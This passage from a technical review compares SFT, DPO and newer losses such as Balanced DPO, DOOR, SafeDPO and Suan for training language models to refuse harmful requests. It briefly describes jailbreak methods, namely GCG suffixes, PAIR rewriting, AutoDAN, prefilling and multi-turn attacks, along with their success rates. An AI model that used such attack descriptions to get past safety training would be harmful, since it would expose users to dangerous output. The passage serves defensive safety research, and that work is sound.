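Here $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the sums for the preferred and the rejected answer. A higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly, so displacement should be worse. Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, but this example uses two. If $s_w$ is (3, 1) and $s_l$ is (3, 2), the score is 11 − 10 = 1. If $s_l$ is (1, 1) instead, the score is 4 − 10 = −6.

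To test the score, the group ran DPO on sets of 512 general preference pairs with different CHES scores. The preferred answers lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in sets with low scores. The number of characters that differed between the two answers did not predict displacement, so similarity in wording is a poor guide to similarity inside the model.

For the safety data, the group used a version of CHES that corrects for answer length. Pairs with two refusals or two harmful answers mostly scored higher than pairs with one of each. When the group kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, DPO increased the refusal rate instead of reducing it. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, but increased refusals less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but when the group kept more, refusals fell again.

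Xu and colleagues had also found that filtering helped. Their model became safer when they removed pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe, although displacement may not be the only reason.

Training on the filtered data still lowered the average log-probability of the preferred answers, by 46 in Gemma and 28 in Llama, even though both models refused more often. A falling probability for the preferred answer is therefore a poor warning sign by itself. Each pair contained one refusal and one harmful answer, so the lost probability presumably moved to other refusals.

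Later work also links displacement to pairs of similar responses. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue. Its method uses ambiguous pairs only as comparisons that indicate a direction for training, not in a DPO-style loss.

However, displacement may also come from interactions between pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that updates on one pair affected related answers in other pairs, and suggests that this interference may cause displacement. Razin and colleagues' theory also allows for this, even when the pairs don't contradict each other. CHES scores each pair separately, so it can't detect a pair that is harmful only in combination with others.

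### The squeezing effect

DPO can also cause problems when the rejected answer is already unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of such an answer moves probability to whichever answer was most likely before.

The effect comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. When training lowers one answer's probability, it raises the score of every other answer in proportion to how likely that other answer already is, so the most likely one gains most. After softmax rescales the scores so that the probabilities sum to 1, the less likely answers may have lower probabilities than before.

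The table shows one such update, with a step size of 1, on a model that usually complies with a harmful request. In the third column, the rejected answer is a harmful answer in another model's style, which this model would rarely write. In the last column, the rejected answer is the model's own usual harmful answer.

| Answer | Before | After lowering the rare harmful answer | After lowering the usual harmful answer |
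|---|---|---|---|
| Usual harmful answer | 70% | 81% | 60% |
| Refusal | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Safe general advice | 14% | 9% | 19% |
| Rare harmful answer | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

DPO makes the model safer when it lowers the probability of the model's usual harmful answer, but less safe when it lowers the probability of a rare one, because the usual harmful answer then becomes more likely.

This example leaves out half of the DPO update, which also pushes up the probability of the preferred answer. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred answer can't become less likely if answers are single tokens and hidden embeddings are fixed. But in real training the embeddings change, and answers are sequences of tokens. Once two answers diverge, the upward and downward pushes act on different contexts and no longer balance out.

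Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models trained on 5,000 examples from general preference datasets. They tracked the preferred and rejected answers, rephrased versions of both, and unrelated text. All of these became less likely during DPO, and the lost probability went to the tokens the model already ranked highest at each position. Over eight passes through the data, the total log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63, a larger and faster rise than SFT produced for the preferred answers (−130 to −90).

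More recent papers agree that the downward push on rejected answers is the source of the problem, but they propose different remedies:

- *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on models that process images and text, finds squeezing when the rejected answer is an "easy negative". The loss on such a pair is already small, but the downward push can remain too strong. The paper blames this unregulated push, not preference training as such.
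- *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same effect. It finds that errors grow fastest in directions where the loss curves steeply, and uses a training method that penalises such curvature.
- *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so that training doesn't drive the probabilities of both answers towards zero.

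*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the squeezing analysis to reinforcement learning, with a score that identifies harmful tokens before each update.

### What squeezing implies for SFT before DPO

Ren and Sutherland found that both the preferred and rejected answers lost more probability during DPO when the model had more SFT beforehand. Their analysis suggests that this happens because long SFT concentrates probability on a few answers and makes the rejected ones rarer, both of which strengthen squeezing. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) cites another analysis, which similarly found that DPO depends heavily on its SFT starting point and mainly lowers the probability of the rejected answers.

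Squeezing should make whichever response to a harmful prompt is most likely after SFT even more likely, whether that response is a refusal or compliance. This is an inference from the mechanism, since Ren and Sutherland did not measure refusal rates.

Their remedy is to run SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answers, so that the rejected ones are no longer rare when DPO begins. They compared this with ordinary SFT and had ChatGPT and Claude choose the better answers. Before DPO, the model trained on both kinds of answer won 47% of comparisons according to each judge. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude. After six passes, the figures were 67% and 54%.

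Ren and Sutherland's remedy, SFT on both the preferred and rejected answers before DPO, is riskier for safety training. They justify it by noting that both answers in a pair are often reasonably good, but in safety training the rejected answer may contain instructions for a crime. SFT on such answers would make the model more dangerous, and the developer would then have to rely on DPO to reverse the damage.

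Using on-policy data is another way to avoid squeezing, because a model rarely samples answers to which it assigns very low probability. But Razin and colleagues used on-policy pairs, and refusals still fell sharply because so many pairs contained two similar answers. The safest pairs should therefore combine a refusal with a harmful answer that the model is fairly likely to give, but successful SFT makes such answers rare.

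### Near-perfect training accuracy, but no refusals

DPO can also fail even when it makes the preferred answer more likely. This happened in one of Menezes and colleagues' three unsuccessful attempts with Manacá-1B, all of which started from versions of the model that had already been through general SFT. The first attempt used ready-made pairs from a Portuguese dataset. The second used pairs in which the rejected answer was the model's own harmful response and the preferred one was a good refusal. The third used third-party data that included about 28,400 pairs.

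The second attempt is the most informative because the model's behaviour did not change despite good training records. After a short first round with almost no effect, the group doubled the learning rate and trained for 153 steps. The model then favoured the refusal in nearly 100% of the training pairs. Yet it refused none of the 16 held-out harmful prompts, and its answers stayed the same even on prompts from the training set.

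Likelihood displacement can't explain this failure, because the preferred answers became more likely during training. Their average reward ended at +0.85. The reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio, and $\beta$ was 0.1, so the average log-ratio was +8.5, which makes a refusal about 4,900 times as likely as before. The average margin between preferred and rejected answers was 1.03, so the rejected answers had an average log-ratio of about −1.8 and were about one sixth as likely as before.

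Menezes and colleagues explain that DPO's training measures compare two fixed texts, whereas the model's behaviour depends on the first token it generates. During training, the model predicts each token of a refusal from the earlier tokens it is given, but in use it has to start the refusal itself. If its first token leads towards compliance, a higher probability for the rest of the refusal makes no difference.

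A simple calculation shows that this explanation is possible. Suppose a refusal has 20 tokens and its log-ratio of 8.5 is spread evenly over them. Each token then gains 0.425, which makes it about 1.5 times as likely. A first token that started at 1% would rise to only 1.5%, so the model would almost always begin with something else. Even if the first token rose from 1% to 100%, it would add only 4.6 to the log-ratio, so the rest must have come from later tokens.

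SFT also trains on fixed text, so that can't by itself explain why the two methods differ. But the SFT loss stays high until each token is likely in absolute terms, and a first token at 1.5% still adds 4.2 to it. DPO's accuracy can be perfect with the token still at 1.5%, because a pair counts as correct as soon as the preferred answer has gained more log-probability than the rejected one.

The group calls the margin of about 1 "perfect", but a DPO margin has no upper limit. At a margin of 1.03, a pair still has about half the influence on training that it had at the start, so the model could have learned more from the same data. Too little training is therefore another possible explanation. The first token's probabilities before and after DPO would help to distinguish the two explanations, but the group does not report them.

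### What safety SFT achieved

SFT on safety examples worked where DPO had failed. The closest comparison uses the first-generation model, which the second DPO attempt also used. According to Hugging Face's *Manacá-1B-Instruct* page, safety SFT raised the refusal rate on held-out harmful requests from 0% to 75%, while over-refusal rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. If the test had the same 16 harmful prompts, the model refused 12 of them after SFT and none after DPO, a difference too large to attribute to chance even with so few prompts.

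The second generation gives a more precise estimate of SFT's effect. Before safety SFT, the model refused 1–3% of harmful requests. Afterwards, it refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests (95% confidence interval 94.1% to 98.7%) and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. The third DPO attempt started from the same model as the safety SFT and failed despite using far more examples.

These experiments don't show that SFT is generally better than DPO for safety, because the methods used different data and the model is small. The model also complied with almost every harmful request before training, which is a difficult starting point for DPO because it works with relative changes. Menezes and colleagues do not describe running DPO after the safety SFT, when the model could already refuse.

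The success of the safety SFT depended on the rest of the training mixture. The final version used 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers to harmless requests that resembled harmful ones or concerned people in crisis, and 1,700 general examples. An earlier version with only 200 general examples refused half of the harmless test prompts.

To study this more carefully, Menezes and colleagues kept the refusals and helpful answers fixed and trained six models with different shares of general data. They tested each model on 16 harmful and 34 harmless prompts. The results they print include these:

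| General data in the mixture | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 32.4% |
| 40% | 93.8% | 8.8% |
| 50% | 87.5% | 5.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 11.8% |

They recommend about 40%. The fall in over-refusal from 11 prompts at 10% to two at 50% is probably real. The results at 40%, 50% and 60% differ by only one or two prompts, and they trained only one model for each share, so the apparent rise at 60% may be noise.

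Raising the share of general data in the experiment also made the dataset larger. The number of safety examples was fixed, so a mixture with 10% general data had about 2,000 examples in total and one with 60% had about 4,500. With the same number of passes, the models with more general data also trained for longer. The lower over-refusal could come from the proportions, the number of general examples or the extra training.

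### Unequal learning from the two answers

Zhao and colleagues propose Balanced DPO to address a different weakness. They argue that a model may learn too much from one answer in a pair and too little from the other, and so memorise particular answers instead of learning why one is better.

Zhao and colleagues measure the mutual information between the prompt and the answer, which is the model's average uncertainty about the next token without the prompt, minus its uncertainty with the prompt. A high value means the prompt makes the answer much more predictable. They interpret this as the model understanding the answer better, though a stock refusal could also be predictable without much understanding. The safe answers tended to have the higher value for harmful prompts, while the rejected answers tended to have it for harmless ones.

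To test whether the imbalance matters, they split 20,000 pairs into two halves, one with small differences in mutual information and one with large, and ran ordinary DPO on each. The imbalanced half produced larger reward margins in training but less safe models. Mistral-7B trained on the imbalanced half scored 1.28 points lower on StrongREJECT, and 4 points lower on harmful prompts from XSTest, another refusal benchmark, than when trained on the balanced half. These differences are small, but as with Manacá-1B, the margin did not reliably predict behaviour.

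Balanced DPO gives the two log-ratios different weights:

$$\lambda_w = \frac{2I_l^{\alpha}}{I_w^{\alpha} + I_l^{\alpha}}, \qquad \lambda_l = \frac{2I_w^{\alpha}}{I_w^{\alpha} + I_l^{\alpha}}$$

$I_w$ and $I_l$ are the mutual information of the preferred and rejected answers, and $\alpha$, which the group set to 1.5, controls the strength of the adjustment. If the preferred answer has twice the mutual information of the rejected one, its weight falls to 0.52 and the rejected answer's rises to 1.48. A further factor keeps the overall size of each update about the same as in ordinary DPO.

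The group trained three chat models on the same 20,000 pairs. The table shows each model's percentage of safe answers before DPO, after ordinary DPO and after Balanced DPO. GCG adds a computer-generated string to a harmful request, and PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly.

| Test | Qwen2-7B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 80.5, 84.0, 92.0 | 47.1, 70.3, 73.5 | 67.5, 78.9, 85.6 |
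| XSTest, harmful prompts | 82.5, 81.5, 84.5 | 75.0, 79.0, 82.5 | 80.5, 82.0, 87.5 |
| GCG | 97.4, 93.5, 98.6 | 77.0, 65.3, 81.8 | 75.4, 90.5, 90.9 |
| PAIR | 58.0, 76.0, 80.0 | 32.0, 72.0, 80.0 | 44.0, 56.0, 58.0 |

Balanced DPO scored higher than ordinary DPO in all 12 comparisons, although some of the gains are tiny. Vicuna's two-point gain on PAIR, for example, amounts to one prompt out of 50. Ordinary DPO made the model less safe in three cases. The largest drop was in Mistral's GCG score, from 77.0% to 65.3%, even though the same training more than doubled its PAIR score. SafeDPO reduced Mistral's GCG score further, to 46.7%.

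On harmful prompts, where the safe answer usually has the higher mutual information, Balanced DPO puts more weight on lowering the probability of the rejected answer. Razin and colleagues' theory instead recommends giving more weight to the preferred answer, which helps to prevent displacement. Since Balanced DPO still improved safety, displacement was probably benign here or not the main problem. That would make sense, because each pair for a harmful prompt contained one safe answer and one unsafe answer.

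It is also uncertain how much of the improvement comes from balancing the two answers. In Qwen2-7B, the weights alone raised the StrongREJECT score by 1.3 points over ordinary DPO, the factor that controls update size raised it by 2.6 on its own, and the two together raised it by 8.0. Zhao and colleagues used only the harmful prompts from XSTest, not the harmless ones that measure over-refusal, so part of the gain could come from a greater tendency to refuse.

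## Is it better to train in sequence, in rounds or with one loss?

The evidence does not settle whether developers who want a safe model should run SFT and then DPO, alternate the two in rounds, or combine them in one loss. Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss works against likelihood displacement, a known weakness of DPO. But most experiments on these schedules test general abilities, and the main safety experiment with a combined loss did not compare it with SFT followed by DPO.

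### How an SFT term holds up the preferred answer

The simplest combined loss adds an SFT loss on the preferred answer to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the added SFT term, which some papers call a retention term. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a gap of 5 between the two log-ratios, the DPO loss is 0.47 whether a refusal has kept its starting probability of 40% or fallen to 0.27%. If $\lambda$ is also 0.1, the SFT term adds 0.09 in the first case and 0.59 in the second, so training favours keeping the refusal at 40%.

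The SFT term matters most late in training. When a pair's scaled margin reaches 4, its weight in the DPO gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.018, but the gradient from the SFT term becomes small only when the model gives the preferred answer's tokens probabilities close to 1. In the safety experiment by Razin and colleagues, adding an SFT term kept the refusal rate from falling.

Developers usually add this term to DPO after a separate SFT stage, not in place of one. Another design mixes DPO with SFT on different prompts to preserve what the model learned from the wider SFT data.

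### Does the second stage erase the first?

The main argument for mixing is that a model forgets its first stage of training during the second. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*. A model with one adjustable number $\theta$, a DPO loss of $(\theta-1)^2$ and an SFT loss of $(\theta-3)^2$ illustrates the idea. DPO moves $\theta$ to 1, and SFT then moves it to 3, where the DPO loss is 4 and the SFT loss is 0, an average of 2. Training on both together stops at $\theta = 2$, where each loss is 1, so the average is also 1. Longer stages don't close this gap, because each stage pulls the model to its own optimum. The theorem shows that, for some datasets, the gap also never vanishes when a simplified language model is trained on the real losses.

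The theorem shows only that such datasets exist, and they may not be typical. It covers DPO followed by SFT, which is the reverse of the usual order but does occur when someone fine-tunes a model that has already had preference training. It also concerns a weighted sum of two losses, which can be far from optimal even in a model that refuses exactly what it should.

In Fernando and colleagues' tests, computing both losses at every step increased the running time by more than 50%. Their ALRIGHT method needs less computation because it updates the model on only one loss per step, chosen at random with weighted probabilities. A variant, MAXRIGHT, chooses the loss with the larger weighted gap from its best achievable value. They prove that, under ALRIGHT, the gap between the combined weighted loss and its best achievable value shrinks towards zero as training continues.

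The experiments used Llama-3-8B, preference pairs from HH-RLHF and SFT answers written by GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' answers with the preferred answers in the HH-RLHF test data. Sequential models won 57–66% of the comparisons, mixed-loss models 82–88% and ALRIGHT models 86–88%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the methods differed by at most about 3 points.

Much of the large difference in win rates may come from style. When asked what goes in a tackle box, a sequential model began with "Lures for fish. And stuff." The jointly trained models gave full lists, much like GPT-4's answers in the SFT data. This is consistent with forgetting, but a GPT-4 judge may also score answers in its own style higher. Neither test measures refusals.

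Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. Their method, SACPO, runs two preference stages, for example DPO for helpfulness and then DPO for safety, with the helpful model as the reference in the second stage. In DPO's theory, the best model multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that depends on the answer's reward. Two stages multiply it by two factors, so in theory the order of the stages doesn't matter.

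Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 50% of the time, a safe and useful answer 25% of the time, and a refusal 25% of the time. Helpfulness training makes both the harmful and the useful answer four times as likely relative to the refusal. Safety training makes the harmful answer 50 times less likely relative to the other two. After rescaling, the model gives the harmful answer 3% of the time, the useful answer 78% and the refusal 19%, whichever training comes first.

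The two theorems are compatible. Wachi and colleagues' SACPO theorem requires each stage to reach its exact optimum, and their second stage has a penalty for moving away from the first. Plain SFT has no such penalty. Fernando and colleagues add that even DPO's penalty can't prevent forgetting in practice, because the preference prompts differ from the SFT prompts. The SACPO theorem therefore shows what sequential training could achieve with ideal optimisation, but it is a poor guide to the results of training on a few thousand pairs.

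### Rounds and merged weights

Meta repeated SFT and DPO over several rounds when it trained Llama 3 in 2024. STAIR, a method for training self-reflection, repeats only the DPO stage. Unlike a single combined run on fixed data, rounds let developers collect new on-policy preference pairs before each DPO stage. But each stage, including the last, still optimises only one loss.

An experiment by Fernando and colleagues suggests that long rounds could be a problem. MAXRIGHT can save time by comparing the two losses only occasionally. When it compared them every 1,000 steps, a 1-billion-parameter model swung back and forth between the objectives and ended further from a good compromise. This is weak evidence, since the experiment tracked losses and used a fixed dataset.

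Forgetting between stages can't happen if neither stage follows the other. Pentyala, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAFT*, train two copies of the same base model with LoRA, one with SFT and one with DPO, and then merge the changes. In its simplest form, the merge is a sum:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta_{\text{SFT}} + \Delta_{\text{DPO}}$$

The weight changes from SFT and DPO can interfere with each other because SFT slightly alters nearly every weight. Pentyala and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the SFT loss that keeps more than 90% of SFT's changes close to zero.

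On six general benchmarks, Mistral-7B averaged 60.9% before training, 60.7% with SFT, 63.3% with DPO and 63.5% with SFT followed by DPO. The last result is close to the 63.1% expected if the two effects added up, because SFT alone did not raise the average. The best merged model reached 65.2%. For Llama-3-8B, SFT followed by DPO scored lower than SFT alone (58.8% against 62.5%), while the best merged model reached 66.3%.

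Part of that advantage comes from choosing the best of several merges by their scores on the same six benchmarks. The choice mattered a great deal, since the merging method behind Mistral's best score gave 58.9% without the penalty, below the base model's score. None of the six benchmarks measures refusal of harmful requests.

Later evidence is less favourable to merging. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports that merging failed to reduce forgetting even in a simple case with two models. Merging may still be useful for adjusting the balance between two goals, as a version of SACPO by Wachi and colleagues does with helpfulness and safety.

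### Separate terms for refusals and harmful answers

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, designed a two-part loss for refusals. They argue that DPO stops too soon when teaching a refusal. For example, if $\beta$ is 0.5 and the harmful answer's log-ratio has fallen to −10 while the refusal's is still 0, the pair's gradient weight is about 0.007. DPO then has almost no further effect on the refusal, even if its probability is still 1%. They also object that DPO puts no direct limit on answers outside the pair.

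Their loss, DOOR, separates the two jobs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DOOR}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_s \mid x, y_h^{<k}) - \frac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma\Big(-\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_h \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x)}\Big)$$

Here $y_s$ is a refusal, $y_h$ is a harmful answer and $y_h^{<k}$ is a randomly chosen number of its opening tokens. The first term is SFT on refusals, but the model sees the beginning of a harmful answer before the refusal, so it learns to stop partway. The second term resembles DPO without a preferred answer. It lowers the probability of the harmful answer and fades as that answer becomes rare. (Pushing without such a limit damaged the models' general abilities.)

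The group trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on 400 harmful prompts. The original models wrote the refusals, and a copy fine-tuned to comply wrote the harmful answers. Every method also had an SFT term on 400 ordinary instructions, to preserve general abilities.

Another version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for refusing, such as "cannot". It finds them by comparing a DPO-trained model with the reference model, so it needs an additional DPO run before its own training starts. A token that is 32 times as likely under the DPO model as under the reference gets twice the usual weight.

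The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with Llama first and Gemma second. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. AutoDAN searches for readable text that gets a request past the model's safety training. The multi-turn attack leads up to the request over several messages.

| Training | Prefilling | GCG | AutoDAN | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
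| None | 54.7 / 34.6 | 30.7 / 19.0 | 19.8 / 9.8 | 52.1 / 55.4 |
| SFT | 7.1 / 1.0 | 14.3 / 15.6 | 13.6 / 2.0 | 51.1 / 50.5 |
| DPO | 21.0 / 6.0 | 13.3 / 14.8 | 13.8 / 4.8 | 52.1 / 44.6 |
| DOOR | 5.5 / 0.9 | 9.3 / 10.6 | 9.5 / 1.5 | 48.9 / 52.5 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 / 0.5 | 9.3 / 10.3 | 8.8 / 2.0 | 44.7 / 34.7 |

SFT on refusals accounts for nearly all of the improvement against prefilling. The second term did more against GCG, where it lowered Llama's attack success rate from 14.3% to 9.3%, a drop of about twice its standard error with 400 test behaviours. Neither term helped much in multi-turn conversations. Llama's multi-turn test has only 94 conversations, and even W-DOOR's improvement over the untrained model amounts to seven of them.

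An ablation shows that much of the benefit comes from the data. Without harmful openings in the training prompts, SFT, DPO and DOOR all became much more vulnerable to prefilling. DPO gained less from the openings than the other two. After a harmful opening, the DPO model gave refusals a lower probability than the original model did, which supports the claim that DPO mainly suppresses harmful answers.

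Over-refusal is harder to judge because the prompts used to measure it probably include some harmful ones. The group reports refusal rates of about 40%, even for the untrained models, on "350 safe queries" from XSTest, which has only 250 safe prompts. Llama refused 40.9% of the 350 queries before training, 39.6% after SFT, 45.6% after DPO, 40.7% after DOOR and 44.0% after W-DOOR. The rates for SFT and DOOR are close, so DOOR's extra safety doesn't seem to come from a general increase in refusals.

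This experiment compares SFT, DPO and a combination on the same data, but it does not include a model trained with SFT on the refusals and then with DPO. DOOR's advantage over DPO is therefore not evidence that training with one loss works better than training in sequence. SFT with harmful openings, followed by DPO on pairs with the same openings, might have done as well as DOOR.

### Abilities that the SFT term did not protect

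A loss term that keeps the preferred answers probable does not necessarily preserve anything else the model learned. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B with SFT and then with a combined loss, setting both $\beta$ and $\lambda$ to 0.5. The combined loss was length-normalised, dividing each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens so that long answers would not dominate.

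As intended, the preferred answers' average log-ratio per token did not fall. It was +0.05 by the end of training, compared with −14.2 for the rejected answers. At least 96% of the margin came from the fall in the rejected answers' log-ratio. Yuan trained no model without the SFT term, so we can't tell how far the preferred answers' log-ratio would have fallen without it.

Yuan then tested three tasks based on company filings, with 160 questions each. For extraction, the model had to pick out a company's stock symbol, a section and a date. For the second task, it had to write a structured command for a software tool, and for the third, routing, it had to give a question one of five fixed labels. Two-thirds of the preference pairs rewarded long, detailed prose, and none covered extraction or routing.

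| Task | Correct before | Correct after | Change | 90% interval across training runs | 90% interval across questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.6 | −2.1 to +1.0 | −1.8 to +0.9 |
| Tool commands | 98.8% | 95.2% | −3.5 | −4.6 to −2.5 | −5.3 to −2.0 |
| Routing | 93.8% | 63.6% | −30.2 | −35.7 to −24.7 | −34.9 to −25.5 |

An ordinary significance test can't show that an ability survived, because a small study may miss a real loss. Yuan therefore used an equivalence test, which requires evidence that any change is small. The plan set a band of 5 points either way, and an ability counted as preserved only if both 90% intervals lay entirely inside the band and at least seven of the eight training runs also fell inside it. Requiring a 90% interval to lie inside the band is equivalent to running two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate, to rule out a loss of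 5 points or more and a gain of 5 points or more.

Extraction passed. Tool commands narrowly failed because one interval reached −5.3. Both intervals for that task exclude zero, so the loss was real but probably small. Routing failed by a wide margin. The model often invented labels in the right style, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2", or chose the wrong label.

Yuan fixed this plan after seeing two of the eight training runs and before starting the other six. The verdicts are the same if only those six runs are counted. The dates come only from Yuan's own records, but the outcome went against the plan's main hypothesis that all three abilities would survive.

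Routing suffered most of the three tasks, and its short labels least resembled the long preferred answers. With so few tasks, this pattern is only suggestive. It raises a concern for safety because short refusals learned in SFT could suffer in the same way if the DPO pairs reward long, helpful answers. Yuan did not test refusals, so this is a guess.

### Is any variant better than plain DPO?

Yuan accurately cites Li (2026), *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, for the finding that none of 20 DPO variants outperforms ordinary DPO. The finding is narrower than it sounds. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics problems, with five seeds per variant. The 20 variants include ordinary DPO, so Li made 19 comparisons and therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by 19 and requires a p-value below 0.0026.

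Plain DPO solved 49.8% of the problems. The two best variants, ORPO (53.9%) and DPOP (53.6%), both support the preferred answer directly. ORPO builds an SFT loss into preference training, and DPOP penalises any fall in the preferred answer's probability. Their differences from plain DPO had p-values of 0.013 and 0.019, which would be significant in a single comparison but miss the threshold corrected for multiple comparisons. Only SimPO, which drops the reference model, differed significantly from plain DPO, and it solved fewer problems (38.2%).

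The variants can miss that threshold and still differ from plain DPO. From the reported means and spreads, a 95% confidence interval for ORPO's advantage runs from about 1 to 7 points. ORPO would fail Yuan's equivalence test, since a gain of more than 5 points is still possible. The advantage may also have little to do with preferences, because SFT alone reached 54.4% on the same test.

The ranking also changed with model size. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA, SimPO came first with 85.8%, ahead of DPO (83.9%) and SFT (76.4%). Li did not test safety or a sequence of SFT and DPO, so the results mainly give reason to distrust rankings from small models and small differences between losses.

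### Building safety into the preference loss

SafeDPO swaps the preferred and rejected answers in some pairs so that a safe answer always beats an unsafe one. Kim and colleagues also subtract a constant $\Delta$ from the scaled margin when a pair contains one safe and one unsafe answer. With $\Delta$ at 1, such a pair starts with a gradient weight of 0.73 instead of 0.5, and the model has to separate the two answers further before that weight becomes small. They prove that $\Delta$ doesn't change the ideal solution, in which unsafe answers have zero probability, so it can only affect how close real training gets to that solution.

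Kim and colleagues' experiment includes SFT followed by plain DPO. They fine-tuned one model on the preference dataset and used it as the starting point for SafeDPO and for three versions of DPO, which differed in whether they used helpfulness labels, harmlessness labels or only pairs with a safe preferred answer. SafeDPO needs no additional model or training stage, so apart from the safety labels it takes about the same resources as DPO. They report a substantial gain in safety with competitive helpfulness. For SACPO, they tested models released by its developers, Wachi and colleagues, so that comparison doesn't control for training conditions. Wachi and colleagues mainly compared SACPO with Safe RLHF, a more complex method based on reinforcement learning.

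A newer method, Suan, alters the loss more. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, compare the two answers' raw probabilities and move the reference model into a separate penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Suan}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} + \tau\Big) + \beta \sum_{y \in \{y_w, y_l\}} \log \cosh\Big(\tfrac{1}{2} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big)$$

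The first part is nearly zero for a pair the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. If a refusal is 10,000 times as likely as the harmful answer and $\tau$ is 1, the pair has a weight of about 0.00004, whereas plain DPO would give it a starting weight of 0.5. The second part is zero when an answer's probability matches the reference and grows as the probability moves away in either direction. Like an SFT term, it resists a fall in the preferred answer's probability, but it also resists a rise. It also limits how far training can suppress the rejected answer.

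Cherednichenko and Klypa fine-tuned base models from eight families on general instructions, then trained each on the same safety preference data with DPO, SafeDPO, Suan or IPO. DPO and SafeDPO made the models much safer but increased over-refusal and lowered the quality of ordinary answers. IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin, avoided most over-refusal but barely improved safety. Suan came close to DPO's safety without the increase in over-refusal or the loss of quality, and it lowered the probability of the preferred answers far less than DPO or SafeDPO did.

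This is a direct comparison with SFT followed by DPO, using the same starting models and pairs. However, the tuning was unequal, because Cherednichenko and Klypa chose Suan's settings after trying several and checking safety, over-refusal and helpfulness, but ran the rival methods with the default settings from those methods' papers. They also tried several values of $\beta$ for DPO and SafeDPO on Llama-3.1, and Suan still did better on over-refusal and helpfulness. This makes unequal tuning a less likely explanation for Suan's results on Llama-3.1, but that is only one of the eight families.

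## Does a self-reflection step at answer time add to trained safety?

A self-reflection step can make a safety-trained model much safer, mainly against jailbreaks that get past its training. It adds little on plain harmful requests, because a trained model already refuses them. Most experiments add it to a single finished chat model, so they can't show whether it helps more after SFT, after DPO or after both.

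### Two ways to check an answer

In one form of self-reflection, the model writes a full draft of its answer, follows instructions to write a critique of it, and then rewrites it. The user sees only the final version.

In the other form, software pauses the model every few dozen tokens and checks the partial answer. If the text fails the check, the software either deletes the most recent text and makes the model try again from an earlier point, or ends the answer with a refusal.

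In both forms, the check has to catch a harmful answer and the revision has to repair it. Suppose a share $p$ of first attempts is harmful, the check catches a share $c$ of those, and the revision repairs a share $f$ of the ones caught. If revision never makes a safe answer harmful, the remaining rate is

$$p_{\text{final}} = p\,(1 - cf)$$

SFT and DPO lower the share of draft answers that are harmful ($p$), but they may also change the share of those that reflection catches ($c$) and the share of caught answers that it fixes ($f$). With $p$ at 10%, $c$ at 0.8 and $f$ at 0.9, 2.8% of answers remain harmful after reflection. If training lowers $p$ to 4% without changing $c$ or $f$, 1.1% remain harmful. Reflection still removes the same proportion of harmful answers, so there is no interaction on the proportional scale. But if the training also lowers $c$ to 0.3, because the model's harmful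 answers become harder to recognise, 2.9% remain harmful, and the training brings no improvement when reflection is used.

### Pausing every 32 tokens

*Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025) presents Progressive Self-Reflection, a method that checks the text every 32 tokens. At each pause, the software prompts the model to judge whether the answer so far, quoted in the prompt, is harmless or harmful. The software then compares the probabilities of "harmless" and "harmful" as the next word, without having the model write a critique. If "harmful" is more likely, the software goes back to the last point that passed, and the model tries again from there or gives a safe fallback answer.

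In the experiments, the model always generated the most likely next token, so a second attempt from the same point with the same context would produce the same text. Much of the self-reflection step's effect presumably comes from the fallback answer or some change in the context.

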